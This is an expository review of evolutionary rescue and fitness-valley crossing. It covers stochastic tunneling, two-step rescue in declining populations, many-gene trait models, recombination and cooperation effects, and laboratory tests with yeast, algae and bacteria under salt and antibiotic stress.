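Suppose the wild type of an asexual species mutates to an intermediate at rate u₁, and the intermediate mutates to a double mutant at rate u₂. The double mutant has an advantage s over the wild type, and the intermediate has a disadvantage δ, which is zero if the first mutation is neutral.

In a small population, the single mutant can replace the wild type through genetic drift, and the second mutation then arises and spreads. In a large population, drift rarely takes the single mutant that far, but a double mutant can arise from it while it is still rare. This process is called stochastic tunneling. In *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) calculated its rate for mutations that accumulate in the cells of a developing cancer.

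*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) explains the rate by counting the individuals in an intermediate lineage, because each is another opportunity for the second mutation. A neutral lineage has roughly a 1 in T chance of lasting T generations. If it does, it grows to about T individuals, so it includes about T² individuals over its lifetime. Each has about a u₂s chance of producing a double mutant that establishes. (The chance of establishment is s instead of 2s because offspring numbers in this model are not Poisson.) The lineage will probably succeed once T² reaches 1/(u₂s), and its chance of lasting that long is √(u₂s). If u₂ is 1 in 100,000 and s is 0.1, it must last about 1,000 generations, and about 1 lineage in 1,000 does.

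Selection usually stops the lineage of a harmful intermediate from growing beyond about 1/δ individuals, where δ is the intermediate's disadvantage. The lineage contains 1/δ individuals on average over its whole existence, so its chance of success is u₂s/δ. With a disadvantage of 2%, the average is 50 individuals and the chance of success is 1 in 20,000. A disadvantage well below 2√(u₂s), which is 0.2% in this example, makes almost no difference, so the neutral result applies.

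Since Nu₁ new intermediates arise per generation in a population of N, the average wait for a successful one is

1/[Nu₁√(u₂s)] generations if the first mutation is neutral, and

δ/(Nu₁u₂s) generations if it is harmful.

The formula for neutral intermediates holds for populations between about 1/√(u₂s) and 1/u₁, which is 1,000 to 100,000 individuals if both mutation rates are one in 100,000. In smaller populations, the intermediate usually takes over by drift first. That takes about 1/u₁ generations regardless of population size, because a smaller population produces fewer intermediates but each is more likely to take over. In larger populations, many intermediate lineages grow at once and the wait becomes √[π/(2Nu₁u₂s)]. The formula for harmful intermediates holds from about (1/δ)ln[δ²/(u₂s)] individuals, which is 300 in this example, up to about 25 million.

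The table gives the approximate average wait in generations.

| Population size | Neutral first mutation | First mutation with a 2% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 320,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 2,000 |

When the intermediate mutant is harmful, the wait is longest in populations of moderate size, which are too large for drift to overcome selection but too small to produce many double mutants. Weissman and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each of many combinations of parameter values, and the results closely matched their theory. The largest error, about 30%, occurred where Nu₁ is close to one, at the boundary between the neutral formula and the one for larger populations.

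Wider valleys can be surprisingly easy to cross if every intermediate is nearly neutral. With the same mutation rates, needing a third mutation makes each initial mutant only about ten times less likely to succeed, as long as the population is well above 10,000. The few lineages that drift to a large size produce so many mutants that a further step adds little difficulty. If the intermediates are clearly harmful, each extra step multiplies the chance of success by another small factor, u/δ.

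A population may also have an easier route, such as a single beneficial mutation that leads to a dead end. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* finds that populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take this route, while smaller and larger ones more often cross the fitness valley.

### Two mutations in a shrinking population

A declining population does not have thousands of generations in which to acquire the mutations it needs. A population of one million that shrinks by 10% per generation is down to about one individual after 131 generations. The lineage carrying only the first mutation may also be declining, in which case it dies out unless a second mutation arises in time.

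The chance of a two-step rescue follows from the same counting of individuals. Let the wild type decline at a rate r and the intermediate at a slower rate r₁, and let P be the chance that a double mutant establishes. As in the one-step formula, the wild type produces N₀u₁/r mutants, which are now only intermediates. By the same sum, each founds a lineage with an average of 1/r₁ members, including the founder. A fraction u₂ of these produce a double mutant, and a fraction P of the double mutants establish. The expected number of successes is therefore

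(N₀u₁/r) × (1/r₁) × u₂ × P

and the chance of rescue is one minus e raised to minus this number, as before.

Suppose a population has a million individuals, both mutation rates are one in 100,000, r = 0.1, r₁ = 0.05 and P = 0.2. The wild type produces 100 intermediates, and each leaves a lineage of 20 individuals on average, for a total of 2,000. These produce an average of 0.02 double mutants, of which 0.004 establish, so the chance of rescue is about 0.4%. If the first mutation were enough and had the same 20% chance of establishing, 20 of the 100 mutants would establish on average, and the chance of failure would be about two in a billion.

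The population would need to start with about 173 million individuals for an even chance of rescue, compared with 35,000 if one mutation were enough. Needing a second mutation multiplies the required size by r₁/u₂, which is 5,000 here. Needing a third, with another intermediate that declined at the same rate, would multiply it by 5,000 again. This is one reason doctors combine drugs that a pathogen can resist only through separate mutations.

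The intermediate in this example is fitter than the wild type, with an absolute fitness of 0.95 compared with 0.9. Natural selection favors both mutations, so there is no fitness valley, yet the population will almost certainly die out. In a stable population, the intermediate would have had time to take over and eventually produce double mutants.

The chance of rescue is sensitive to how fast the intermediate declines. If it shrinks by 1% per generation instead of 5%, its average lineage has 100 members and the chance of rescue rises to 2%. If it exactly replaces itself, the average lineage size is infinite and the formula no longer works. The square-root rule for neutral lineages applies instead. For Poisson offspring numbers, each intermediate's chance of success is √(2u₂P), or 0.2%, and the 100 intermediates together have about an 18% chance of saving the population.

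The order in which the mutations can occur also matters. If either can come first and both intermediates decline by 5%, there are two independent routes and the chance doubles to 0.8%. Three mutations that can occur in any order have six routes. Weissman and colleagues showed that the rates of such routes add up when the intermediates are clearly harmful, but the gain is smaller when they are nearly neutral, because the routes then depend on the same few large lineages.

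### Escape from medical treatment

Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2003), in *Evolutionary dynamics of escape from biomedical intervention*, developed a general version of this calculation for viruses, bacteria and cancer cells under treatment. They used a branching process in which each type of individual has its own absolute fitness and its own mutations to other types. The calculation starts with the chance that a fully resistant individual establishes, uses that to find the chance for a variant one mutation away, and continues back to the wild type. The method handles any network of mutations, including side branches and several resistant variants.

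It also produces a critical population size, above which escape becomes likely. Greener's *A Deadly Selection* gives an example for a tumor, in which the key quantity is R/(1 − R), the average number of descendants of a cell with absolute fitness R, not counting the founder. Leaving out the founder is appropriate when mutations happen only at birth. In the example above, it lowers the opportunities for mutation from ten to nine per wild-type founder and from 20 to 19 per intermediate, so the chance of rescue falls from 0.40% to 0.34%.

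Iwasa and colleagues allowed for genetic diversity before treatment, which can matter more than any of these details. Suppose the intermediate had a 1% disadvantage in the old environment. Mutation–selection balance would have kept its frequency at about one in 1,000, so the population would start with 1,000 intermediates, ten times as many as the wild type produces during its decline. They would raise the chance of rescue from 0.4% to about 4%. A few double mutants might also exist already, which would need no further mutation.

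### When do two-step rescues become the more likely kind?

Often a single mutation of large effect could save the population, but such mutations are rare. In the example, the probability that a wild-type individual starts a two-step path to a double mutant is 20u₁u₂, or two in a billion. If a direct rescue mutation with the same chance of establishment arises at a rate of five in a billion, one-step rescue is more likely. But if every mutation rate were ten times as high, the direct rate would rise tenfold to 50 in a billion, while the two-step rate would rise a hundredfold to 200 in a billion because it depends on the product of two mutation rates.

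Osmond, Otto and Martin (2019), in *Genetic Paths to Evolutionary Rescue and the Distribution of Fitness Effects*, studied this switch with Ronald Fisher's 1930 geometric model. The model represents each organism as a point whose coordinates are its traits. Fitness falls with distance from an ideal point, and a mutation is a random step in any direction. After a sudden environmental change, the wild type is too far from the ideal to replace itself. Rescue requires getting close enough for absolute fitness to exceed one.

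Osmond and colleagues found that rescue through several mutations becomes the main route as the mutation rate rises and the environmental change gets more severe. A severe change leaves the wild type so far from the ideal that one mutation is very unlikely to close the gap, but two moderate ones may. Lineages with only some of the needed mutations can serve as what the paper calls a "springboard", even though they are dying out themselves. Greater severity still lowers the total chance of rescue because it makes both routes less likely, especially the one-step route.

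The paper also compares rescue with adaptation in populations that are certain to survive, and finds that the threat of extinction favors fewer mutations with larger effects. A secure population can accumulate small improvements slowly, but a declining one has only a short time to become able to grow. Alexander and colleagues point out that a shrinking population also loses more beneficial mutations by chance, and that this extra loss falls mainly on those with mild benefits.

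### When only a few mutations are available

In the standard geometric model, every mutation is a new random step, so a population that produces enough mutants will eventually produce one that helps. Real organisms may have only a handful of relevant mutations, such as those that change a drug's binding site without destroying the protein. In *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes*, Wahl and Campos (2023) therefore drew a limited set of random mutations at the start of each simulation and allowed only those to occur, alone or in combination.

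The restriction always lowered the average chance of rescue, even though the number of mutants and the average quality of the mutations stayed the same. Suppose one mutation in ten would save the population. If 50 mutants arise and each carries a different random mutation, over 99% of populations will get at least one rescue mutation. If only ten mutations exist, about 35% of populations will have no rescue mutation among them, however often they recur.

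In one series of simulations, Wahl and Campos gave the wild type an absolute fitness of 0.8. They drew 1,000 sets of ten available mutations and simulated 1,000 populations with each set. The average chance of rescue was 36%, but it ranged from zero to nearly 100% across sets, and a substantial share of the sets rarely or never allowed rescue. An average over many species or pathogens may therefore poorly predict the chance of rescue for any one of them.

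Combinations of mutations did little to help at low mutation rates. With one mutation per 1,000 births, rescued individuals carried only about 1.1 mutations on average. At higher rates they carried more, and rescue was considerably more common than a formula for single mutations predicted. But the chance of rescue leveled off below 100%, because some sets of mutations contain no combination that restores growth. In the standard model, by contrast, rescue was almost certain once more than about 1% of births produced a mutation.

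Wahl and Campos expect the restriction to matter most for viruses and other organisms with small genomes. If they are right, the standard model overestimates the risk of resistance in such pathogens, and treatment doses based on it are higher than necessary. However, their simulations leave out initial genetic variation, which is often the main source of rescue.

### How recombination helps and hinders

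The calculations so far assume that each offspring inherits all its genes from one parent. Recombination lets sexual organisms and some microbes combine mutations from two individuals, so a double mutant can arise without either lineage mutating twice. Recombination can also separate the mutations when a double mutant mates with the wild type.

Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, compared these effects in populations of stable size. A little recombination speeds up the crossing, but it slows the crossing down once the recombination rate, the fraction of offspring in which the two genes are reshuffled, rises above roughly the double mutant's advantage. In one example, with 100 million individuals and an advantage of 5%, a recombination rate of about 2.5% cut the average wait to about a twentieth of that in an asexual population,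 while rates well above 5% made it about 200 times as long.

When nearly all potential mates are wild type, frequent recombination breaks up double mutants faster than they can spread. Both single mutations must first become common enough, despite selection against them, for new double mutants to make up for these losses. In the example, each must reach a frequency of about one in 1,000, or 25 times its usual level. Drift is less likely to take them that far in a larger population, so the wait grows exponentially with population size. If the single mutations are almost neutral, recombination does little to shorten or lengthen the wait.

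In a shrinking population, the chance of rescue also depends on how many double mutants are present at the start. Recombination brings that number closer to what random pairing of the two mutations would produce. If double mutants were especially unfit in the old environment, they are rarer than random pairing would make them, and recombination creates more. Once the new environment has made them more common than random pairing would, recombination breaks them up.

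If the earlier population of a million starts with 1,000 carriers of each single mutation and the recombination rate is 5%, matings between the two kinds of carrier initially produce about 0.05 double mutants per generation, compared with 0.02 from new mutation. A double mutant with a 20% chance of establishment has an absolute fitness of about 1.12, assuming Poisson offspring numbers. When it mates with the wild type, 5% recombination reduces its average number of double-mutant offspring to about 1.06, so its lineage can still grow. If the genes are on different chromosomes, the recombination rate is 50% and the average falls to 0.56, so the combination soon disappears.

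Recombination separates the two mutations less often as the wild type dies out, because a double mutant that mates with a carrier of either mutation does not lose the combination. But by then, very few individuals may be left to produce a double mutant. Alexander and colleagues noted in 2014 that models of multi-step rescue rarely included recombination, so most of the available formulas apply best to asexual organisms or to mutations that lie close together in the genome.

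## How do many-gene traits, gradual change and cooperation alter the odds?

Many traits that matter for survival, such as body size, vary continuously because hundreds or thousands of genes each have a small effect. Selection can use existing variation to shift the average of such a trait a little in every generation, so the population does not have to wait for one rare mutant. The population survives if the average moves fast enough.

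### A sudden shift

*When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?*, the 1995 paper by Gomulkiewicz and Holt, describes a trait with an optimum value. Fitness is highest at the optimum and falls away on both sides along a bell-shaped curve. A sudden environmental change moves the optimum and leaves the population's average behind. Let d be the distance between the two, G the genetic variance (the part of the trait's variance that responds to selection) and V the breadth of the curve, which is larger when a mismatch costs less fitness. W_max is the absolute fitness of a population whose average is at the optimum. From one generation to the next,

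d(t + 1) = (1 − G/V) × d(t)

N(t + 1) = N(t) × W_max × e^(−d(t)²/(2V))

The average closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, d, each generation, so it moves quickly at first and then more slowly. The population shrinks until d is small enough for absolute fitness to exceed one.

The table uses G = 0.5, V = 11 and W_max = 1.14, the values from *Environmental fluctuations can promote evolutionary rescue in high-extinction-risk scenarios* (Peniston, Barfield and colleagues, 2020). It compares shifts of 3.8 and 4.3 standard deviations of the trait.

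| Generation | Population (shift of 3.8) | Absolute fitness | Population (shift of 4.3) | Absolute fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.59 | 10,000 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1,256 | 0.76 | 581 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 438 | 0.88 | 125 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 289 | 1.03 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 553 | 1.10 | 79 | 1.09 |
| 40 | 1,616 | 1.13 | 214 | 1.12 |

Both populations recover in the model because it leaves out chance and their numbers never reach zero. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore chose a critical size below which chance deaths, inbreeding or an Allee effect would probably drive a population extinct. The longer a population stays below that size, the greater the risk. If the critical size is 100, the population with the smaller shift never falls below it, while the other is below it from generation 12 to 32.

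Unlike in rescue by a single mutation, starting size here serves only as a buffer and doesn't affect how fast the average trait value moves. After the larger shift, a population falls to about 0.5% of its starting size, so one that began with just over 20,000 individuals would stay above 100. Genetic variance (G) has a much stronger effect. Halving it lowers the minimum after the smaller shift from about 280 individuals to nine.

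The model also holds genetic variance constant, although small populations tend to lose it. Barfield and Holt (2016), in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, let heritability (the genetic share of the trait's variance) fall as the population shrank. The decline then slowed adaptation, which prolonged the decline. In one set of calculations where only the starting size differed, a population of 1,000 recovered and one of 700 shrank toward zero.

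Barfield and Holt considered this link between numbers and variance too rigid, so they also simulated individuals with their own genes. They took 100 populations that had evolved separately under identical conditions and exposed 100 copies of each to the same sudden change. Overall, 44% of the copies survived, but 98% of the copies of one population did, compared with 3% for another. Differences in genetic variance at the time of the change accounted for about half of this variation, so even a good measurement of that variance would leave much of the outcome uncertain.

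### Following a moving optimum

Climate change and many other stresses build up gradually. When the optimum starts to move, the population barely responds, because selection is weak near the top of the fitness curve. As the average trait value falls further behind, selection grows stronger, until the trait changes as fast as the optimum. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes the result as a constant lag. In the notation above, if the optimum moves by c per generation, the lag settles at cV/G.

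A longer lag means lower fitness, so there is a greatest rate of change that a population can follow:

c_max = G × √(2 ln(W_max)/V)

For the population in the table, the limit is about 0.078 standard deviations per generation. The sudden shift of 4.3 cut that population to 50 individuals. If the same shift took 100 generations, the lag would never exceed 0.95, absolute fitness would stay at about 1.10 or higher, and numbers would not fall. But if the optimum kept moving at 0.1 per generation, the lag would approach 2.2 and the population would eventually shrink by 8% per generation. A population that falls too far behind a steadily moving optimum cannot catch up, whereas one that declines for a while after a sudden shift can still recover because the optimum stays put.

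When a population follows a moving optimum closely enough, adaptation prevents a decline instead of reversing one. Ferriere and Legendre (2013), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks, adaptive dynamics and evolutionary rescue theory*, note that theorists have called both "evolutionary rescue".

Weak selection can be dangerous when the optimum keeps moving. On a broad, flat fitness curve, a population must lag far behind the optimum before selection is strong enough to move its average trait as fast as the optimum moves. If the curve's variance were 40 instead of 10, the limit in the example would fall from 0.078 to 0.046. Very strong selection is no better, because with a variance of 1, so many individuals would be too far from the optimum that the population would shrink even in an unchanging environment. If the curve flattens out far from the optimum, selection weakens as the lag grows, and *Impacts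 of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* describes tipping points beyond which the lag increases indefinitely.

A population can keep up with a changing environment more easily if individuals adjust during their own lifetimes. If they can make half of each required change this way without reducing their fitness, evolution has to supply only the other half, so the population can follow an optimum that moves twice as fast.

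Simulations in the 1990s by Reinhard Bürger and Michael Lynch suggested that the sustainable rate of change is typically limited to about 10% of a standard deviation per generation, though they thought the limit might be as low as 1%. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, put it at 2–4%. They simulated about 120,000 sexual populations of 1,000 individuals, with most characteristics drawn from surveys of natural populations. Only 5% of the populations kept up with the optimum for the full 240,000 generations, typically changing by 3% of a standard deviation per generation. The survivors also received about twice as much new variation from mutation as the others, and correcting for this lowered the figure to about 2%.

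The example's limit of 7.8% is higher partly because half of the trait's variance is genetic. If only a fifth were genetic (a heritability of 0.2), the limit would be about 3%. The simulations may overestimate survival times because they restored every population to full size after each round of selection. The median population lasted 141 generations under that assumption, but only 47 if a single generation with 50% mortality counted as extinction.

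Slower change also helps when rescue depends on a single mutation. *Adapt or perish* (Marrec and Bitbol, 2020) models microbes whose division rate gradually falls toward zero, along with mutants that can grow in the final environment. As in Tuffaha and Wahl's model, mutants that arise late are more likely to succeed, here partly because the shrinking wild type leaves them more room. In one example, a mutant that arose just before the wild type vanished had about an 80% chance of taking over, but by then few wild-type microbes remained to produce one. Slower deterioration made rescue possible in smaller populations and at lower mutation rates.

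### Why asexual populations lose the optimum

Standard theory for asexual populations assumes an infinite number of individuals. Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of the fittest*, find that this makes it far too optimistic about rapid change. In their model, an offspring's trait differs from its parent's by a small random step of typical size σ, and the optimum moves at a constant speed c (in units set by the birth rate and the strength of selection). An infinite population settles at a fraction

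1 − c²/(2σ²) − σ/2

of its carrying capacity, so it dies out only if c exceeds about 1.4σ. Simulated populations collapsed at much lower speeds, even when they contained many thousands of individuals.

The reason lies in who leaves descendants. Without recombination, an offspring starts from its single parent's trait value. Individuals far behind the optimum fall further behind as it moves on, and their lineages end. In an infinite population, everyone alive descends from an ancestor that was at the optimum. The faster the optimum moves, the further the bulk of the population trails and the rarer such individuals become. In a finite population, the expected number at the optimum drops below about one when

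ln K < c²/(2σ³)

where K is the carrying capacity. The required size therefore rises steeply with speed. If 10,000 individuals are just enough at one speed, about 10¹⁶ are needed at twice that speed. With σ = 0.01, a population of 10,000 loses the optimum at about 30% of the speed that would destroy an infinite population, and a population of a million at about 37%. These figures use only the largest terms in the theory, so they are approximate.

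At that point the smaller population still fills roughly 90% of its carrying capacity and looks healthy. But its fittest members are no longer at the optimum, and future generations descend from them and inherit the shortfall. Hall and colleagues call the resulting loss of fitness the "loss load". If the fittest individual is a distance z from the optimum, the loss load is z²/2 plus a smaller correction. As the population shrinks, its fittest individual tends to be further from the optimum, which shrinks the population further.

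The optimum disappears here because the expected number of individuals with it is less than one. This can happen even in a population large enough for genetic drift, which is a different process, to be negligible.

The formula for population size matched the simulations almost perfectly when Hall and colleagues entered the simulated position of the fittest individual. Predicting that position from theory alone was harder, because it depends on a step size that they could estimate only roughly. The effect also requires frequent mutations that each change the trait only slightly. If mutations are rarer and larger, a lucky lineage can jump back to the optimum from well behind it. Sexual populations in the simulations did not collapse early, because recombination lets the bulk of the population produce well-adapted offspring. But this comparison assumed that a practically unlimited number of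 genes control the trait, and sexual populations may be more sensitive to population size when fewer genes control it.

### Populations that depend on cooperation

Some bacteria survive an antibiotic by jointly releasing an enzyme that breaks it down, which works only if there are enough of them. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* (Goldberg and Friedman, 2021) models such populations under a second stress, such as heat. A mutant can grow despite the new stress, but only while the total population exceeds a critical size. A rescue mutation must therefore arise early enough for its lineage to grow to that size before its ancestors fall below it.

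Suppose a population of a million shrinks by 10% per generation and a mutant lineage grows by 10%. Ignoring chance and crowding, the times in generations are:

| Critical size | Ancestors fall to it | Mutant lineage grows to it | Time available | Share of mutants that arise in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | – | 131 | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 87 | 48 | 39 | 98% |
| 500 | 72 | 65 | 7 | 52% |
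| 1,000 | 66 | 72 | none | 0% |

A critical size of 100 eliminates most of the time available for rescue but few of the mutants, because most arise early. The odds of rescue then fall sharply over a narrow range as the critical size increases, and above about 700 no time is left. In Goldberg and Friedman's simulations, a higher mutation rate could not help at that point. Only mutants that were already common when the stress began could have saved the population.

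Two species that depend on each other face worse odds, because both must adapt. If each had an independent 10% chance, both would succeed only 1% of the time. If they also compete for food, the first to adapt crowds out its partner and speeds its decline. Cheaters, which benefit from cooperation without contributing, make rescue rarer still, because they hold the number of cooperators close to the critical size even before the stress begins. In populations that started with cheaters, rescue occurred only when cooperators grew far better than cheaters at low numbers, and the surviving populations contained no cheaters.

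These simulations included chance only in the timing of mutations, and they mixed all individuals together. In nature, cooperators often live next to their relatives, which may improve their prospects. Falling below the critical size also may not make extinction inevitable. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* analyzes a population with an Allee effect in which continuing evolution makes the extinct state unstable, so the population may recover after a decline.

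### When adaptation shrinks a population

J. B. S. Haldane pointed out in 1932 that natural selection can harm the population in which it acts. Ferriere and Legendre illustrate this with trees. A taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbors, so selection favors height. Once all the trees are taller, none gets more light than the others, and each uses energy to grow wood that it could have used to make seeds.

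Suppose a population starts with an absolute fitness of 1.2, and each takeover by a taller variant lowers everyone's absolute fitness by 4%. After five takeovers, absolute fitness is 0.98 and the population is shrinking, even though the winning variant had the higher relative fitness every time. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide when it leads to extinction.

A population with a strong Allee effect may go extinct abruptly, because a small further change in a trait can remove the last population size at which it could sustain itself. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, evolution in how individuals choose sites usually steadied the population. With a strong Allee effect, however, it could alter the population's irregular swings until they reached the extinction threshold.

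A changing environment can also lead a population into this trap if the trait values that selection favors are viable at first but later stop being so. Ferriere and Legendre conclude that low genetic variation may then help, because it slows harmful adaptation, and that small populations may escape such traps more easily. Both conclusions reverse the usual advice for rescue. They rest mainly on models, and *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that few researchers have looked for evolutionary suicide in real populations.

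### Good and bad years

Peniston and colleagues added random fluctuations in the optimum to the two sudden shifts in the table above, and counted a population as extinct once it fell below 100 individuals. Without fluctuations, every population survived the shift of 3.8 and none survived the shift of 4.3. With fluctuations, some populations went extinct after the smaller shift, because a run of bad years could push them below 100, but about 20% survived the larger shift, because a run of good years could slow their decline and give them more time to adapt.

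Fluctuations helped substantially only when good and bad years came in runs. When each year was independent of the last, they helped only slightly, and in more detailed simulations of individuals they did not help at all. Very large fluctuations were harmful because populations could not keep up with them. Conditions in the first 20 generations mattered most. They predicted with 96% accuracy which populations would survive the larger shift, while conditions in generations 41 to 60 predicted survival no better than guessing that every population would die out.

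The same pattern appeared when rescue depended on a single mutation and the birth rate fluctuated. Occasional good years raised the average number of births before extinction, which increased the supply of mutants but barely changed each mutant's chance of establishment. Fluctuations therefore helped populations with low mutation rates and hurt those with high ones. Peniston and colleagues caution that all these effects are small compared with those of starting size and the severity of the change. The benefit may also disappear if the optimum keeps moving, because no early period is decisive in that case. Bürger and Lynch found that when the optimum moved steadily, larger fluctuations made populations die out sooner.

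## What have laboratory experiments shown?

The theory predicts how often populations survive, so researchers testing it need many copies of the same population and have to let some of them go extinct. Bacteria, yeast and single-celled algae suit this work because hundreds of populations fit on a few plastic plates and go through many generations in weeks.

### What counts as a test

A laboratory test of evolutionary rescue must use a stress that the ancestor cannot survive. Otherwise the population is never in danger, and the experiment measures ordinary adaptation. Alexander and colleagues noted in 2014 that there were many laboratory studies of adaptation, but fewer let the wild type decline and the population die out.

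The number of replicates matters most when rescue is rare. If each population has a 1% chance of rescue, an experiment with 100 populations has a 37% chance of recording no rescues, while one with 800 has a 0.03% chance. *Phenotypic plasticity in evolutionary rescue experiments* (Chevin, Gallet and colleagues, 2012) describes a liquid-handling robot as crucial to the yeast experiments for this reason.

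Researchers must also show that the survivors changed genetically, because cells can become more tolerant by adjusting their physiology, and some bacteria survive antibiotics by entering a temporary resistant state. Researchers can grow the survivors without the stress for several generations, long enough that temporary tolerance should have faded, and then expose them again. They can also confirm that the stress is still present, since a drug may have lost its strength.

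Experiments with the green alga *Chlamydomonas* show why such checks are needed. Bell describes lines that had evolved in salty water and could survive a sudden move to 20 grams of salt per liter, which killed their ancestors. But the ancestors also survived at 20 grams if they first spent time in mildly salty water. After the same preparation, the evolved lines tolerated about 40 grams. Their offspring from crosses with the ancestor kept part of this extra tolerance, even though sexual reproduction removes the chemical marks on DNA that asexual cells can pass on. The lines had therefore changed genetically, but comparing them with their ancestors without preparing either would have exaggerated how much of their tolerance was new.

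### Population size

In *Evolutionary rescue can prevent extinction following environmental change*, Bell and Gonzalez (2009) moved hundreds of yeast populations of different sizes into normally lethal concentrations of salt. Some recovered, in as little as 25 generations, and their numbers followed the U-shaped curve that Gomulkiewicz and Holt had predicted. Rescue required a population above a clear threshold size, large enough to contain resistant cells and withstand chance losses.

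Under the rescue formula, the chance of rescue rises gradually with population size, but the rise can look like a sharp threshold. If the number of successful mutants is proportional to population size, the chance rises from 10% to 90% as size increases about 22-fold. In a series of tenfold dilutions, most of that rise would occur within one or two steps.

These populations already contained rare resistant cells. Samani and Bell (2010) tested new mutations by starting each yeast population from a single clone and growing the populations in vessels of different sizes, at rising concentrations of salt. Larger populations eventually grew faster at a salt concentration that almost completely stopped their ancestor's growth. They produced more resistant mutants, and their best mutants also tolerated salt better. The simplest rescue formula leaves out the second effect because it gives every mutant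 the same advantage.

Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, grew bacteria in wells of 0.2 or 1.5 milliliters and then added one of four lethal doses of the antibiotic streptomycin. After 86 hours, 3 of the 47 small populations had survived, compared with 25 of the 48 large ones. (The paper gives the total as 29, one more than these figures add up to.)

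The two results fit the theory well. The large populations had 7.5 times the volume of the small ones. If the supply of successful mutants is proportional to volume, a survival rate of 52% in the large populations implies about 9% in the small ones, or four survivors out of 47.

Ramsayer and colleagues separately estimated that a mutation to resistance arises about once in 3.9 billion cells. The small populations held 0.4 to 1 billion cells and the large ones 3 to 7.5 billion. At that rate, between 10% and 22% of the small populations and between 53% and 85% of the large ones should have produced at least one resistant mutant before exposure to the drug. The observed survival rates, 6% and 52%, are just below these ranges, which is consistent with chance eliminating some of the mutants.

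Higher doses made the doomed populations shrink faster, but they did not detectably change the chance of rescue. This also suggests that rescue came from standing variation, because a faster decline reduces the supply of new mutations but not of variants already present.

Several checks indicated that the survivors' resistance was genetic. In an earlier experiment in the same study, cells from rescued populations stayed resistant after about seven generations without the drug. In the test of population size, the populations that died out had no resistant cells, although a temporary response to the drug should have produced some there too. Streptomycin was still strong enough to kill sensitive cells after 72 hours.

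### Genetic variation, sex and mutation rate

Ramsayer and colleagues varied genetic diversity while keeping population size the same. They grew eight bacterial populations separately for about 100 generations and then pooled them. They started some new populations from the pool and others from single cells taken from it. After 53 hours of exposure to the antibiotic streptomycin, 40% of the populations started from single cells had survived, compared with 60–80% of those started from the pool, depending on the dose.

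Diversity raised survival, as expected, but by less than the number of resistant cells would suggest. The diverse populations contained on average more than ten times as many resistant cells. If every resistant cell had an equal and independent chance of saving its population, ten times as many would raise survival from 40% to 99%. Perhaps a few populations held most of the resistant cells, like the jackpots in Luria and Delbrück's fluctuation test, so the average overstated the number in a typical population.

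All the treated populations shrank at first, but among the diverse ones, those that later recovered declined more slowly in the first 22 hours. Resistant cells were becoming more common before total numbers began to rise. In the test of population size, populations with a higher share of resistant cells at 48 hours had also declined less during the previous day. A doctor or conservationist who measures the rate of decline may therefore be able to recognize a rescue before the population begins to grow.

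Lachapelle and Bell (2012) tested the effect of recombination. They exposed *Chlamydomonas* populations to rising concentrations of salt, varying both whether a population reproduced sexually and whether it descended from one clone or several. The few populations that survived the highest concentration were all sexual and founded from several clones. Members of a single clone have almost no genetic differences for sex to recombine, while selection in an asexual mixture can only favor the best of the original clones.

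In a later experiment, Bell kept the alga in the dark, where it can survive only by feeding on acetate. Long-term asexual lines almost always died out, while most populations founded from outcrossed sexual stock survived. Recombination can in theory help or hinder rescue, but it helped in these experiments. This was probably because many founders already carried useful variants, so good combinations could form repeatedly.

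Fewer experiments have varied the mutation rate directly. Couce and colleagues (2015) found that the antibiotic cefotaxime always killed a normal strain of *E. coli* at concentrations that two mutator strains could survive, which agrees with Tuffaha and Wahl's model. An earlier comparison by Perron and colleagues (2006) could not show whether the mutation rate affects rescue, because almost all the bacterial lines survived, whether they were mutators or not. Experiments can fail to show what affects rescue if the stress is too mild or if it kills every population.

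### Sudden and gradual change

Lindsey and colleagues (2013) carried out the largest test of how the speed of change affects bacteria. They repeatedly moved 1,255 populations of *E. coli* into fresh medium containing the antibiotic rifampicin. According to Macmillan's *Apply What You’ve Learned*, a textbook exercise based on the experiment, all the populations started without the drug and ended at the same maximum concentration. One group reached the maximum at the first transfer, another halfway through, and the third only at the end.

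| Schedule | Populations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 801 | Very few survived |
| Moderate | 270 | Intermediate survival |
| Gradual | 184 | Most survived |

Gradual exposure helps populations survive partly because a slower decline allows more mutants to arise. Lindsey and colleagues found a second reason in the survivors' genes. The few survivors of sudden exposure had a single mutation in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Survivors of gradual exposure usually had two or more mutations.

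The researchers then engineered bacteria with each mutation separately. Some mutations helped only at low concentrations and could not have saved a population at the maximum concentration, but they allowed a later mutation to provide high resistance. After sudden exposure, "that two-step path leading to the double mutant is not available," Benjamin Kerr, who led the laboratory, explains in the University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013). The most resistant type could evolve only through a series of less resistant types in a particular order.

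A low dose can make the second mutation much more likely. In the earlier example of two-step rescue, each declining intermediate lineage gave only about 20 chances for that mutation. At a low dose, the same intermediate can grow and take over its well, which gives a million chances in every generation if the well holds a million cells. Kerr is concerned that traces of antibiotics in farm and industrial runoff may prepare bacteria for high doses in the same way.

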